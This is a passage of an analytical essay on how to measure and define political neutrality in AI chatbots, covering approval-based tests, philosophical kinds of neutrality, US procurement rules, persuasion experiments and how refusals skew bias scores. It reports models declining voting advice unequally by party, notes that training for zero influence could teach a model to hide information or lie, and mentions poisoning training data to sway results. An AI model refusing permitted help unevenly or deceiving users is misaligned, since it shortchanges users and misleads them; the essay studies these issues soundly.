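The researchers also tried simply instructing the models to take a neutral stance. People, especially Republicans, then saw less slant in the answers. They also rated the answers as higher in quality and said they were more likely to trust them and to consider using the model. Without the instruction, one of Alibaba's models argued for abolishing the death penalty and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. With it, one of Google's models gave strong arguments on both sides and said that the states remain divided.

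Low slant and high approval are different standards. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may have no slant and still not get the most approval possible. The two studies' findings also seem to conflict on what people want. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to unslanted answers, while in the PARETO study each side gave its highest approval to answers that argued its own case.

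The difference may come from how the studies classified answers. In PARETO, the researchers decided in advance which answers were one-sided, while in the slant study the public decided, and people may not notice a slant they share. Some answers may therefore have scored as unslanted because many readers agreed with them.

### Does approval measure fairness?

If people approve of whatever they agree with, their ratings may not be a good measure of fairness. To avoid this, Stray originally proposed asking people whether a text fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the text they want. The later study included similar statements, but they didn't separate fairness from agreement very well. Agreement with "This AI response is fair" was no more than 2% lower on average for a balanced answer than for one that argued the reader's own case. If readers had been judging fairness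 independently of their own views, agreement should have been higher for the balanced answer.

Stray and colleagues found that all seven ratings were positively correlated and concluded that the statements measure a single underlying attitude. "Approval" is therefore a reasonable summary of the ratings, but asking about fairness doesn't provide an independent check on approval.

The rule can still work with biased raters if their biases run in opposite directions. Readers on one side call a one-sided answer fair and their opponents call it unfair, so it gets about 0.75 from the first group and less than 0.50 from the second. In written comments on answers they liked, readers praised agreement with the user for 36% of one-sided answers and 10% of balanced ones. For 40% of the balanced answers they liked, they praised the answer's impartiality even where it disagreed with the user. These percentages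 are approximate because a language model coded the comments.

Style is harder to rule out. The most common reasons people gave for liking an answer had little to do with politics. Of the comments on balanced answers that people liked, 88% praised a respectful, neutral tone, 72% praised clarity, and 3% mentioned evidence. Stray and colleagues removed formatting such as bold type and kept all the answers short, which limits some differences in style but not in tone. A pleasant tone probably raises approval on both sides and leaves the gap between them about the same, but it could still change which answer wins. A pleasant, empty answer could score higher with both sides than an informative but blunt one.

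Similarly, the neutral instruction in the slant study may have reduced perceived slant mostly by changing the vocabulary of the answers. Harrison notes that the instruction made answers more likely to include words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Researchers could test this explanation by adding those words to a one-sided answer without changing its arguments. If perceived slant fell by as much as it does with the full instruction, readers would be responding mostly to the vocabulary.

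Approval from both sides also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. Stray and colleagues expect the rule to favour accuracy anyway, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They present this as a hypothesis for future work and can't test it with their 20 issues, which they chose because the disagreements are about values. The expectation is plausible when one side can spot the other's mistake, but sometimes both sides make the same one. Suppose both sides of the car-ban debate wrongly believe that most shoppers arrive by car. An answer that repeated the error would offend nobody, while one that corrected it might lose approval from both. Hall accepts that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant.

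### The hostile media effect

People with strong views on an issue tend to see even-handed coverage of it as biased against them. Researchers call this the *hostile media effect* and have replicated it many times. On the most divisive questions, equal approval might therefore mean low approval from both sides. Stray suggests that the best possible answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side.

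That would be a discouraging result, but the rule would still work, because it compares answers with each other rather than against a minimum score. If both sides are equally suspicious, all the scores fall and the same answer wins. The effect is also useful. The more strongly an answer makes one side's case, the less fair the other side is likely to find it, so Stray and colleagues hope the best compromise will contain the strongest arguments each side can make without its opponents calling them misleading.

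Unequal suspicion of AI is a bigger problem. If conservatives distrusted AI more than liberals and marked every answer down by 0.10, an answer with equally good arguments for both sides would show a gap of 0.10. The rule would then favour an answer tilted towards conservatives to offset their distrust. This didn't happen on average in the PARETO study, where the balanced answers had a gap of only 0.01.

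Unlike real users, those readers didn't know which company's model they were rating. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive with participants who had first read a short message describing it as biased against their party.

Testers therefore have to choose between measuring approval of the text and measuring approval of the product. Ratings made without the brand name are better for judging whether the text is fair, but they may not predict whether both sides will trust the chatbot, which was the original purpose. Ratings made with the brand name would serve that purpose better, but a politician could then lower one side's approval by attacking the company, and the chatbot would have to change its answers to satisfy the rule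 even though nothing was wrong with them.

### Who counts as a side

Equalising approval first requires choosing which groups to compare. Stray and colleagues defined two sides per issue with a survey question. For gun control, people chose between stricter measures and protecting broad Second Amendment rights, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues had found six viewpoints on much the same question. The wording of a question also affects which side a person falls on. The PARETO materials describe the student-debt question in two ways, as cancelling $10,000 per borrower and as cancelling debt without that limit. Someone who supports limited relief but opposes wiping out the debt would be "for" on the first wording and "against" on the second.

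For future work, Stray and colleagues suggest using data to identify the sides. A tester would choose a number of positions, k, and any group with sufficiently similar views would qualify for representation if it made up at least 1/k of the population. Stray's 2025 essay suggests that testers may be able to handle only three to five groups, and even with five the threshold is 20%. If wheelchair users who want exemptions from the car ban make up 2% of a city, the method would guarantee them a place only if k were at least 50. With a smaller k, they might still get a place if others shared their view.

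Stray also mentions that a position could count because it is "consequential to many people". That might help the wheelchair users, but clustering opinions can't measure how consequential a position is. He warns that someone could manipulate the process by making a position look more popular than it is, for instance by planting text in a model's training data.

Once a group counts as a side, its size no longer matters. In the car-ban example, the 40% who oppose the ban have as much influence on the answer as the 60% who support it. This is the main difference from matching the population, and it protects minorities from being outvoted.

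Some critics argue that treating unequal groups equally preserves the existing imbalance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, which the rule favours, and that people disagree about who has more power. The first reply fails when the powerful group is the smaller one. On a tax that affects only the very rich, for instance, giving a small group of wealthy opponents equal influence would add to the power they already have. The second reply is better, because a developer who wanted to correct for power would have to take a position on who has it, often within the same dispute the answer is about.

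### A side that is hard to please

The rule gives people a reason to be stingy with approval. In an invented example, a tester compares two answers about the car ban.

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents, rating generously | Opponents, rating harshly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space for both sides | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| More space for opponents | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

If opponents of the ban rate generously, the first answer wins with an approval gap of zero. If they give low ratings to any answer that takes the case for the ban seriously, the second wins, so being less tolerant gets them a more favourable text. The effect is the same whether they rate this way strategically or out of sincere outrage.

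This isn't quite a veto, because the rule always chooses an answer. If opponents gave every answer a zero, they would lose all their influence, and the frontier would contain only the answer that supporters liked best, probably an argument for the ban. A side gains most by approving only of answers that lean its way.

Stray accepts that some hard-to-please groups will hold repugnant views. He argues that factions shut out of democratic politics are likely to turn against democracy, so a model should usually include them, though Stray and colleagues make an exception for cases such as imminent incitement to violence. The risk of exclusion is a reason to give such a group a hearing, but not to move the answer further towards it the more it dislikes its opponents. Theories of public reason would count only the objections of idealised reasonable citizens, whereas a survey counts everyone's, whatever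 their reasons. A tester who removed unreasonable raters would weaken the incentive to favour groups that dislike their opponents, but would also take the decision about what counts as neutral back from the public.

### Paid American volunteers

Both studies surveyed only Americans. The PARETO participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were mostly women, with an average age of 40, though their racial make-up was close to the country's. The researchers filled their quotas of liberals and moderates within days, but conservatives were harder to find, so they raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to attract more of them.

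Age, sex, ethnicity and employment had little effect on approval, so a sample with a representative proportion of men would probably have given similar results. But people who volunteer for online studies may be unusual in other ways, such as being more comfortable with AI or more patient with opposing arguments. Either would make equal approval look easier to reach than it is.

The method can be used in any country, since it needs only a list of sides and people to rate the answers. But as with population match, the results hold only for one country at one time. Harrison reports that surveys as large as the slant study are too expensive to repeat regularly.

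Stray's solution is to train a model to predict how each side would rate an answer. Developers would need something like this anyway, because users ask far more questions than anyone could survey people about. But in 2025 Hall told Harrison that AI could not yet predict people's perceptions accurately, and the slant study found that models' judgements of political bias often differed from the public's. Until the predictions improve, a developer can use equal approval to check a sample of answers, but can't rely on it to choose an answer to each new question.

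## Neutrality of aim, of effect and of treatment

Agreement with the public, balance and equal approval are all standards for a model's answers. People who accuse an AI company of taking sides often also mean that it set out to favour a party, or that its chatbot wins votes for one. Political philosophers distinguished these charges decades ago because critics also make them against governments.

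### How a town can be neutral

John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), asked how a state could be neutral between its citizens' "comprehensive doctrines", their overall views about how to live and what is right. He first considered neutral procedures, which people can justify without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality and consistency. For example, a council with ten allotments and fifty applicants could draw lots. Rawls didn't claim this neutrality for his theory, because its principles of justice are substantive moral claims.

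He also separated what a state intends from what it causes. *Neutrality of aim* means not intending to favour a view. In the passage Fisher and colleagues quote, it rules out any state action "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine over another. Suppose a town moves its weekly market from Saturday to Wednesday solely to reduce traffic. The move is neutral in aim, even though Jewish traders who keep the Sabbath can now take a stall and traders with weekday jobs have to give theirs up.

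*Neutrality of effect* means not in fact helping a view. The town isn't neutral in this sense, because it has made life easier for one religious group. Rawls thought a just state could be neutral in aim, but he gave up on neutrality of effect because any constitution influences which ways of life gain followers, and he considered it futile to try to cancel that influence.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), looked at how much someone helps or hinders each side, and wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". If two neighbours are competing for a gardening prize, a friend who lends one a spade and the other a spade and a hose departs slightly from neutrality, while a friend who spends every weekend working in one of the gardens departs much further. Raz also held that people are neutral in the full sense only if they help both sides equally because it is equal, and not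 by coincidence. Fisher and colleagues argue that perfect neutrality is impossible, but they rely on the idea of degrees because they think one AI system can come closer to it than another.

*Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) defends *neutrality of treatment*, which a state meets if it is equally accommodating to rival views. In practice, this means handling them all by the same rule, and the standard depends on neither the state's motives nor the results. A library might offer every local club its meeting room for two hours a week. If the chess club flourishes but the brass band folds because it needs more time, the library has still treated them alike.

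### Two firms, one set of answers

In an invented example, two firms sell chatbots that give the same answers, equally often, to every question. Both chatbots support the city-centre car ban whenever anyone asks about it. Firm A's managers favour the ban and told the people who rate its training answers to prefer ones that support it. Firm B told its raters to ignore politics, but its training text happened to contain many more articles for the ban than against it.

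Their opinion profiles are identical, so their skew scores are too, whichever reference point a tester picks. They also handle opposing requests the same way, and they should have the same effect on users who don't know which firm made them. Only the firms' aims differ, so no test of the answers can detect the difference.

| Kind of neutrality | Evidence that bears on it | What a skew score adds |
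|---|---|---|
| Aim | Instructions to raters, choices of training data, system prompts, published rules for the model's behaviour | A reason to look for these documents |
| Effect | Experiments comparing people who used the chatbot with people who didn't | A guess about the direction of any influence, but not its size |
| Treatment | Matched pairs of prompts that differ only in which side they favour | Little, unless the questionnaire contains such pairs |

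Anthropic's published instruction for Claude to be even-handed is evidence of the company's aim, though a firm could publish a rule and not enforce it. Fisher and colleagues correctly object that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent, but courts routinely infer intent from documents, and a written instruction like Firm A's would be hard to explain away. Intent is harder to establish when a company employs hundreds of raters, who may have aims that no manager shares.

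A firm's intent also becomes less clear once it has measured its model's skew. Suppose Firm B learns that its chatbot favours the ban and releases it anyway. It knows about the lean but didn't set out to create it. If it retrains the chatbot until it scores zero, it has deliberately moved the answers against the ban. Firm B would say it was aiming at neutrality, but the strength of that defence depends on whether a score of zero on that test is neutral.

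Matched pairs are good evidence about treatment if everyone agrees on the rule a model should follow. Fisher and colleagues describe two conflicting standards. Under "uniform neutrality", a model gives about the same answer whatever it knows about the user. Under "reflective neutrality", each user gets a model whose bias matches their own. A sycophantic chatbot fails the uniform standard but comes close to the reflective one, because it agrees with whoever is asking. If its users were evenly split on an issue, its skew might even average out to zero. It applies the same rule to everybody, but few people who want a neutral chatbot would accept that rule. Treating all views by the same rule is therefore not enough unless the rule is a good one.

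### What the US order demands

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. One is "truth-seeking", which covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The other is "ideological neutrality", which combines two different demands.

The order requires models to be nonpartisan and not to "manipulate responses" to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). This rule is about the model's behaviour, so it is closest to neutrality of treatment. The order also requires neutrality of aim, since developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It doesn't mention users' opinions, so it doesn't require neutrality of effect. It also doesn't mention opinion scores or a reference point.

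Firm B satisfies the ban on intentional encoding because its lean was an accident. Firm A might satisfy it too, if it published its instructions to raters where users could easily find them. The order requires that vendors be able to comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, so this part of the neutrality rule works as a transparency rule when a lean is openly declared. The order doesn't define "manipulate" or "dogma", so it is less clear whether either firm satisfies the ban on manipulated responses. That depends on whether a model can manipulate an answer when nobody meant it to, and on whether support for a car ban is a dogma.

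The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, details of content filters, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts. The documents are mostly evidence about aim, and the results of the paired prompts are evidence about treatment. The memo sets no passing score, and it expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

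An agency can also ask about changes a vendor made to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government. This includes changes made to satisfy a European law, but not those made to satisfy the order itself.

Agencies have since written their own versions. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff, adds independent testing, including "prompt-pair bias analysis". The letter repeats the ban on intentional encoding, but it defines algorithmic bias as systematic prejudice or unfairness in "outcomes", whether or not anyone intended it. Firm B could comply with the ban and still count as biased by that definition.

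The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, went through several drafts. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned intentional encoding with no exception for judgments that users could see, so Firm A would have broken the rule even with disclosure. The draft also let the government test models with its own benchmarks and keep those benchmarks secret. Secrecy stops vendors from training their models to pass the test, but it also prevents them from finding out what counts as neutral on it.

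The June draft dropped the reference to DEI but kept "ideological dogmas", according to the law firm Venable (2026). Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final clause, issued on 28 September, replaced the principles with a single duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. The clause no longer bans partisan judgments, but the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content", as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* notes.

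| Text | Names DEI as a dogma? | Rule on partisan or ideological judgments | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | No intentional encoding, unless users ask for it or can see it | Left to later guidance |
| Office of Management and Budget, December 2025 | No | Same as the order | The vendor, if the agency asks for results |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | No intentional encoding | The government |
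| GSA final clause, September 2026 | No | None | The government |

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". The article, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, also reports that contractors may still have to supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request. Looking for ideological content in an AI's answers could test neutrality of treatment, but only if the tester looks equally hard for content from every side. It doesn't measure neutrality of aim or effect.

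The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A day later, the Pentagon took the opposite approach in a memo that calls compliance with the principles mandatory and supplies template contract language (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that contractors will have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that appears to break the rules. One bad answer is weak evidence about any kind of neutrality, because it shows neither an intention nor a pattern. It is still a reasonable basis for starting an inquiry, and how fair the procedure is will depend on what the Pentagon accepts as a response.

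### Whether the order's wording takes sides

The order calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI, and says it includes the use of concepts like unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism". It names no right-wing ideology, but the words "such as" leave room for other ideologies, so an agency could also reject a model that inserted nationalist slogans into its answers.

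The order didn't need to name DEI to prevent the three incidents it cites, though a defender could say that a rule may name the problem that prompted it. The incidents involved an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, a model that would produce content celebrating the achievements of every race except white people, and a model whose answer was that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. A rule could forbid the first as inaccurate and the second as unequal treatment, and people across the political spectrum would reject the third as a bizarre moral judgment.

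The order may also change how vendors handle questions that are partly factual. If a user asks what research has found about unconscious bias in hiring, the truth-seeking principle requires an accurate answer. A cautious vendor might still make its model more hesitant on this topic than on an equally disputed conservative claim, because the order classifies unconscious bias as ideology. The model would then treat the two sides differently because of a rule about neutrality.

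The order's general rule doesn't favour either party, but its definition of DEI does. If a Democratic president banned "ideological dogmas such as Christian nationalism" and listed several conservative ideas as part of it, conservatives would have good reason to doubt that the rule was neutral, even if it applied to everyone on paper. The later texts that omit the reference to DEI are better in this respect, though they still implement an order that contains it.

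### Do leaning chatbots change people's views?

Evidence about effect has to come from experiments on people. Stray describes one from early 2024 by Yujin Potter and colleagues, published as *Hidden Persuaders*, in which 935 registered American voters discussed politics with one of three models. The researchers told the models to have a conversation and include their "own subjective thoughts", but didn't tell them to persuade anyone. People of all political orientations became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden.

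Stray notes that a two-point shift is more than Trump's winning margin in the 2024 popular vote, and imagines an election in which everyone got their news through AI. If one in five Americans asks ChatGPT about politics, as a survey estimates, and each of them shifted by the full two points, the electorate would move by about 0.4 points, which could still matter in a close election. The models were instructed to share opinions, so the result is a poor guide to what they do when someone asks how to register to vote.

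In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot with hidden instructions to answer as a liberal partisan, a conservative partisan or a neutral citizen. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure political topics before and after chatting. In the other, they divided a city's spare money between services such as education and public safety. On average, participants moved towards the chatbot's side, including those from the opposite party. The obscure topics probably made people easier to sway, since few have firm views on them beforehand.

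*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued openly for a candidate. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 election. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters about 10 points.

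These experiments show that a chatbot can influence people's views when it argues for a side or shares its opinions. They don't show how much influence the milder leans found by questionnaires have, because both 2025 studies used models instructed to be partisan. Shifts measured soon after a conversation also don't show how long the change lasts.

### Why skew doesn't predict influence

In the American election experiment, the two chatbots had equally one-sided instructions, but one moved its opponents more than twice as far as the other. A model with twice the skew therefore doesn't necessarily have twice the influence.

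A model's influence depends on its persuasive skill as well as its skew. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Neither method requires changing which side a model takes. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy, so a large effect does not show that a model's arguments are good.

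A chatbot's effect on opinion also depends on its audience. A left-leaning chatbot can't convert people who already agree with it, and people who distrust it may discount what it writes. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning about bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, though its skew presumably stayed the same.

A skew score also comes from questions that users may never ask. A model might choose the left-wing option on every item of a forced-choice test and then give both sides in ordinary conversation, so its score would be extreme even though it had almost no influence on users' opinions. A sycophantic model could show no average skew and still affect opinion, if it leaves both supporters and opponents of the car ban more certain than before. An experiment that measured only the average change in opinion would miss that effect too.

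### A chatbot that changes no minds

Stray argues that it would be a mistake for a developer to try to remove a model's influence on voters. The developer could repeat the voting experiment many times, treat any shift in vote intention as an error, and adjust the model until the shift was close to zero. But this training would penalize every shift, whether the user had good or bad reasons for it. The model would learn to argue against a user who was being persuaded by sound evidence, to hide information, or even to lie.

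He compares this to a problem that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. If engineers penalise a robot for every difference between a room's current and original state, the robot will avoid causing side effects, but it will also resist changes that people make.

The strength of the argument depends on what the training compares. Stray's version seems to compare each user before and after the conversation. If a user arrives halfway through changing their mind because of a newspaper article, the model has to counteract that change to score well. A developer could instead compare users with a control group who read the same newspapers but never talked to the model. Counteracting the change would then count as influence, so training would not reward it.

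The better comparison removes only part of the problem. Suppose 100 people oppose the car ban, and 10 of them do so only because they wrongly believe that most shoppers arrive by car. A chatbot that corrects the mistake moves those 10 towards the ban. To have no net effect, it would have to leave the mistake uncorrected or talk 10 supporters out of their position by some other means. So zero influence remains a bad target whenever the truth helps one side more than the other, even if nobody resists outside arguments.

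The argument is weaker on questions of value. If a chatbot moves thousands of people from caring more about liberty to caring more about safety, its developer can't defend the change by saying that the chatbot corrected a mistake. The shift doesn't prove bias, because people might have heard a good argument they hadn't considered. But it would be reasonable to ask why nearly all of the movement was in one direction.

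Stray's argument therefore gives developers a good reason not to train for zero effect, but the effect is still relevant. He says that a shift towards Biden isn't evidence of bias until someone finds out why it happened, and that persuasion by omitting key information would be unacceptable. Researchers could look for such persuasion by giving a second group an accurate written briefing with both sides' best arguments. If the chatbot moved people much further in one direction than the briefing did, they could check the conversations for false claims and missing arguments. They would first have to agree on what belongs in the briefing, and balanced presentation has the same problem.

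## Declining to answer, and whether that is a stance

If people can't agree on what belongs in a fair briefing, a developer could have the model decline to answer. Critics argue that declining takes a side too, although it looks like the safest kind of neutrality because a model that gives no opinions seems to have nothing to skew. Models also decline in different ways, and testers score refusals by incompatible rules.

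### Three ways to decline

Suppose a user asks whether the city should ban cars from its centre. One model *refuses*, replying that it can't discuss the subject. Another *responds without answering*, perhaps by giving the date of the council's vote or summarising the arguments for and against. A third *states that it takes no position*, and may or may not go on to help.

Fisher and colleagues point out that a refusal is easy to understand but frustrating, while a response that avoids the question gives the user something but can hint at a position. In their schools budget example, a model that gives the current share, 30%, may seem to endorse it. They formally define avoidance as a response far enough from the one the user would prefer. Taken literally, this also covers a flat "no" to someone who wanted "yes", so a tester would have to check separately that the response takes no position.

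Models often say they have no opinion and then argue both sides. When researchers gave GPT-3.5 a quiz statement about protectionism in 2023, it replied that it had no personal opinions and then gave an argument on each side. Ghafouri (2023) reports in *AI in the Gray* that newer OpenAI models did this so often that quizzes became hard to score, so his team counted the arguments for each side instead. On economic questions the totals were almost equal, but on social questions libertarian arguments outnumbered authoritarian ones. A model's statement that it has no opinion therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of its reply is balanced.

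The same problem appeared in real ChatGPT accounts before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 people in five states with close Senate races ask ChatGPT whom to vote for, given a priority such as the cost of living. According to the preliminary results in CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), ChatGPT named a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers and otherwise set out the candidates' positions and left the choice to the user. Two AI graders still placed its voting-advice answers an average of 0.60 points from neutral on a scale from -3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), a mild slant that declining to pick a candidate didn't remove.

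### What a refusal does to the score

When a model gives no answer to a quiz item, testers usually leave the item out, code it as the centre, or count it as a fault. These choices can give very different results.

Suppose a model takes a quiz with 100 items on which two parties disagree. It answers 60, 36 of them closer to Party A and 24 closer to Party B, and declines the other 40. If it had answered them, 10 would have been closer to Party A and 30 to Party B.

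| What the tester does with the 40 declined items | Result |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 60% of answers closer to Party A, a lead of 20 points |
| Codes them as the centre | Party A leads by 12 points (36 minus 24, out of 100) |
| Counts them as faults | A 40% refusal rate, with no direction |
| Adds the answers the model would have given | 46% closer to Party A and 54% to Party B, so Party B leads by 8 points |

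The lean reverses because the full profile is an average of the answered and the declined items, weighted by how many of each there are:

**Party A's full share = (0.60 × 60%) + (0.40 × 25%) = 46%**

From the 60 answers alone, the tester knows that Party A's share of all 100 would be between 36% and 76%. Party B would lead if fewer than 14 of the 40 missing answers went to Party A.

Models probably don't decline at random, so the items they answer are probably not a fair sample, and leaving out the rest can skew the score. If they decline most often on abortion and least often on trade, a score based on the answered items mostly describes their views on trade.

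Coding refusals as the centre instead shrinks any lean in proportion to the refusal rate. The 20-point lead becomes 12 points because the model answered 60% of the items. A model that declined everything would score zero, the same as a model with moderate views on every subject. The model that declined everything would have no score if the tester left out declined items, and the worst possible score if the tester counted them as faults.

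Some developers count refusals as faults when they evaluate their models, as OpenAI does when a model has no valid reason to decline. OpenAI's test also penalises opinions, so to do well a model has to discuss the question without giving a view. OpenAI reports that political refusals were rare, but someone who sees only the overall score can't tell whether a model lost points for refusing or for writing a slanted essay.

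Anthropic reports refusals separately. In its November 2025 test, Llama 4 declined 9% of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 3%, while Grok 4 declined almost none. These rates don't show which requests the models declined. Llama could have declined 9% of each side's requests, or 18% of one side's and none of the other's.

Testers can't easily find out what the missing answers would have been. They can press the model to choose, but Röttger's experiments showed that forced answers often differ from what the same model writes freely. The 10-to-30 split in the example may not match anything the model would tell a user. Testers can at least publish the refusal rate and the range of possible scores next to the headline figure.

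### Real refusals

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots on the Political Compass and a Pew quiz. The researchers gave each chatbot several chances to answer. Google's Gemini consistently declined, saying that as an AI it had no political beliefs or personal preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined far more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which regularly answered but always added context about the debate. When Sonnet 4.5 chose an option, it sometimes described the choice as arbitrary. Recording such a choice without the comment counts what is effectively a refusal as an opinion.

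Most of the other chatbots eventually answered every question except one, which asked them to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. Nearly all of them rated both parties at 50 or gave no answer. The exception, Gab's Arya, gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. The chatbots were therefore most reluctant to take a side on the most openly partisan question in the two quizzes, which is some evidence that refusals aren't random.

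A study from October 2026 found that the same company's model can decline in one product and choose in another. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked AI models about nearly 500 races for Congress and state governorships. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to recommend candidates. When asked through the developer interface with a prompt that demanded a name, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92%.

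OpenAI objected that the developer interface "doesn't reflect the experience people have" with ChatGPT. The objection is fair for ChatGPT's users, but other companies build products on the interface, and their users may get answers that the ChatGPT app would decline to give. Anthropic likewise notes that developers who use its interface don't have to follow the even-handedness standards it sets for its own platforms. "GPT declines to recommend candidates" and "GPT recommends Democrats" can both be accurate because they describe different test conditions.

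The 97% also shows less about the strength of a preference than it seems to. When a prompt rules out declining, a model that slightly favours one party in every race will pick that party's candidate nearly every time, and so will a model that strongly favours it.

Parikh then reran 30 races without internet search, at the request of the news site TechCrunch. The results show how each scoring rule handles real refusals.

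| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Democrat | 24 | 3 |
| Chose the Republican | 1 | 0 |
| Declined | 5 | 27 |
| Democratic share, leaving refusals out | 96% | 100% |
| Democratic lead, coding refusals as the centre | 77 points | 10 points |
| Refusal rate | 17% | 90% |
| Possible Democratic share if it had answered everywhere | 80–97% | 10–100% |

A tester who left out the refusals would report, based on three races, that Grok leaned slightly further towards Democrats than GPT. Coding refusals as the centre would make Grok look fairly moderate. The range in the last row describes Grok more accurately because it leaves the direction of any lean open, whereas GPT would have favoured Democrats however it had answered the missing five.

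Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is built into the model, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds. The results with search turned off fit that explanation. But according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, each request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens, or pieces of text, that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If that text contained instructions about politics, they may have influenced some of Grok's choices or its refusals.

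### Does declining express a view?

Critics who call abstention a stance could mean that it expresses a view on the question, that it affects the outcome, or that it rests on a judgment someone has to defend. An argument for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

A single refusal to discuss the car ban expresses no view about cars. People who *suspend judgment* neither accept nor reject a claim, so someone who hasn't decided about the ban doesn't oppose it. Declining can also mean withholding a view, as voters do when they keep their ballots secret. GPT's refusals in the app look more like withholding than suspending judgment, because it readily chose Democrats elsewhere, but withholding a view doesn't express it either.

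In the Brookings test, a model could rate both parties 50 or decline to rate them. A committed Democrat or Republican would reject the equal ratings as wrong, but a refusal makes no claim about the parties for either of them to reject. A tester who codes refusals as the centre scores them as if the model had rated both parties 50.

If a model writes essays against the car ban but declines to write them in favour, a user who sees both responses will reasonably conclude that it favours one side. Fisher and colleagues warn that one-sided refusal can bias a system as a whole, and Anthropic lists refusing to engage with some arguments as one way a model can unfairly favour certain views.

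*LLMs as voting advice machines*, from the AI Voting Advice Project, describes ongoing research in which fictional voters told 12 models their politics and asked whether to vote Democratic or Republican. The models could reply that they couldn't assist, and they did so 51% of the time. All 700 recommendations they gave matched the voter's stated politics, so any imbalance in a model's totals comes entirely from which voters it declined to advise.

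| Model | Democratic-leaning requests that got advice | Republican-leaning requests that got advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 37 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 declined often, but equally for Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning voters. Mistral's model helped Democratic-leaning voters almost twice as often, while Gemini 2.0 Flash helped Republican-leaning voters more often. These differences are less reliable than the totals suggest, because the researcher produced each set of 60 by running six prompts ten times each with randomness turned down. Gemini 3 Flash's ten recommendations could all have come from one prompt. The refusals may also come from a clumsy filter rather than a preference, but Republican-leaning users would get less help either way.

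### Does declining help one side?

Fisher and colleagues argue that declining to act or take a position "implicitly favors the stronger side". They give the example of international conflicts, where neutrality often benefits the stronger nation. They cite Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010) for this argument, but in its abstract Iwasa makes a different claim, taken from Raz, that both helping and not helping can be neutral or non-neutral. If so, inaction doesn't always favour the stronger side.

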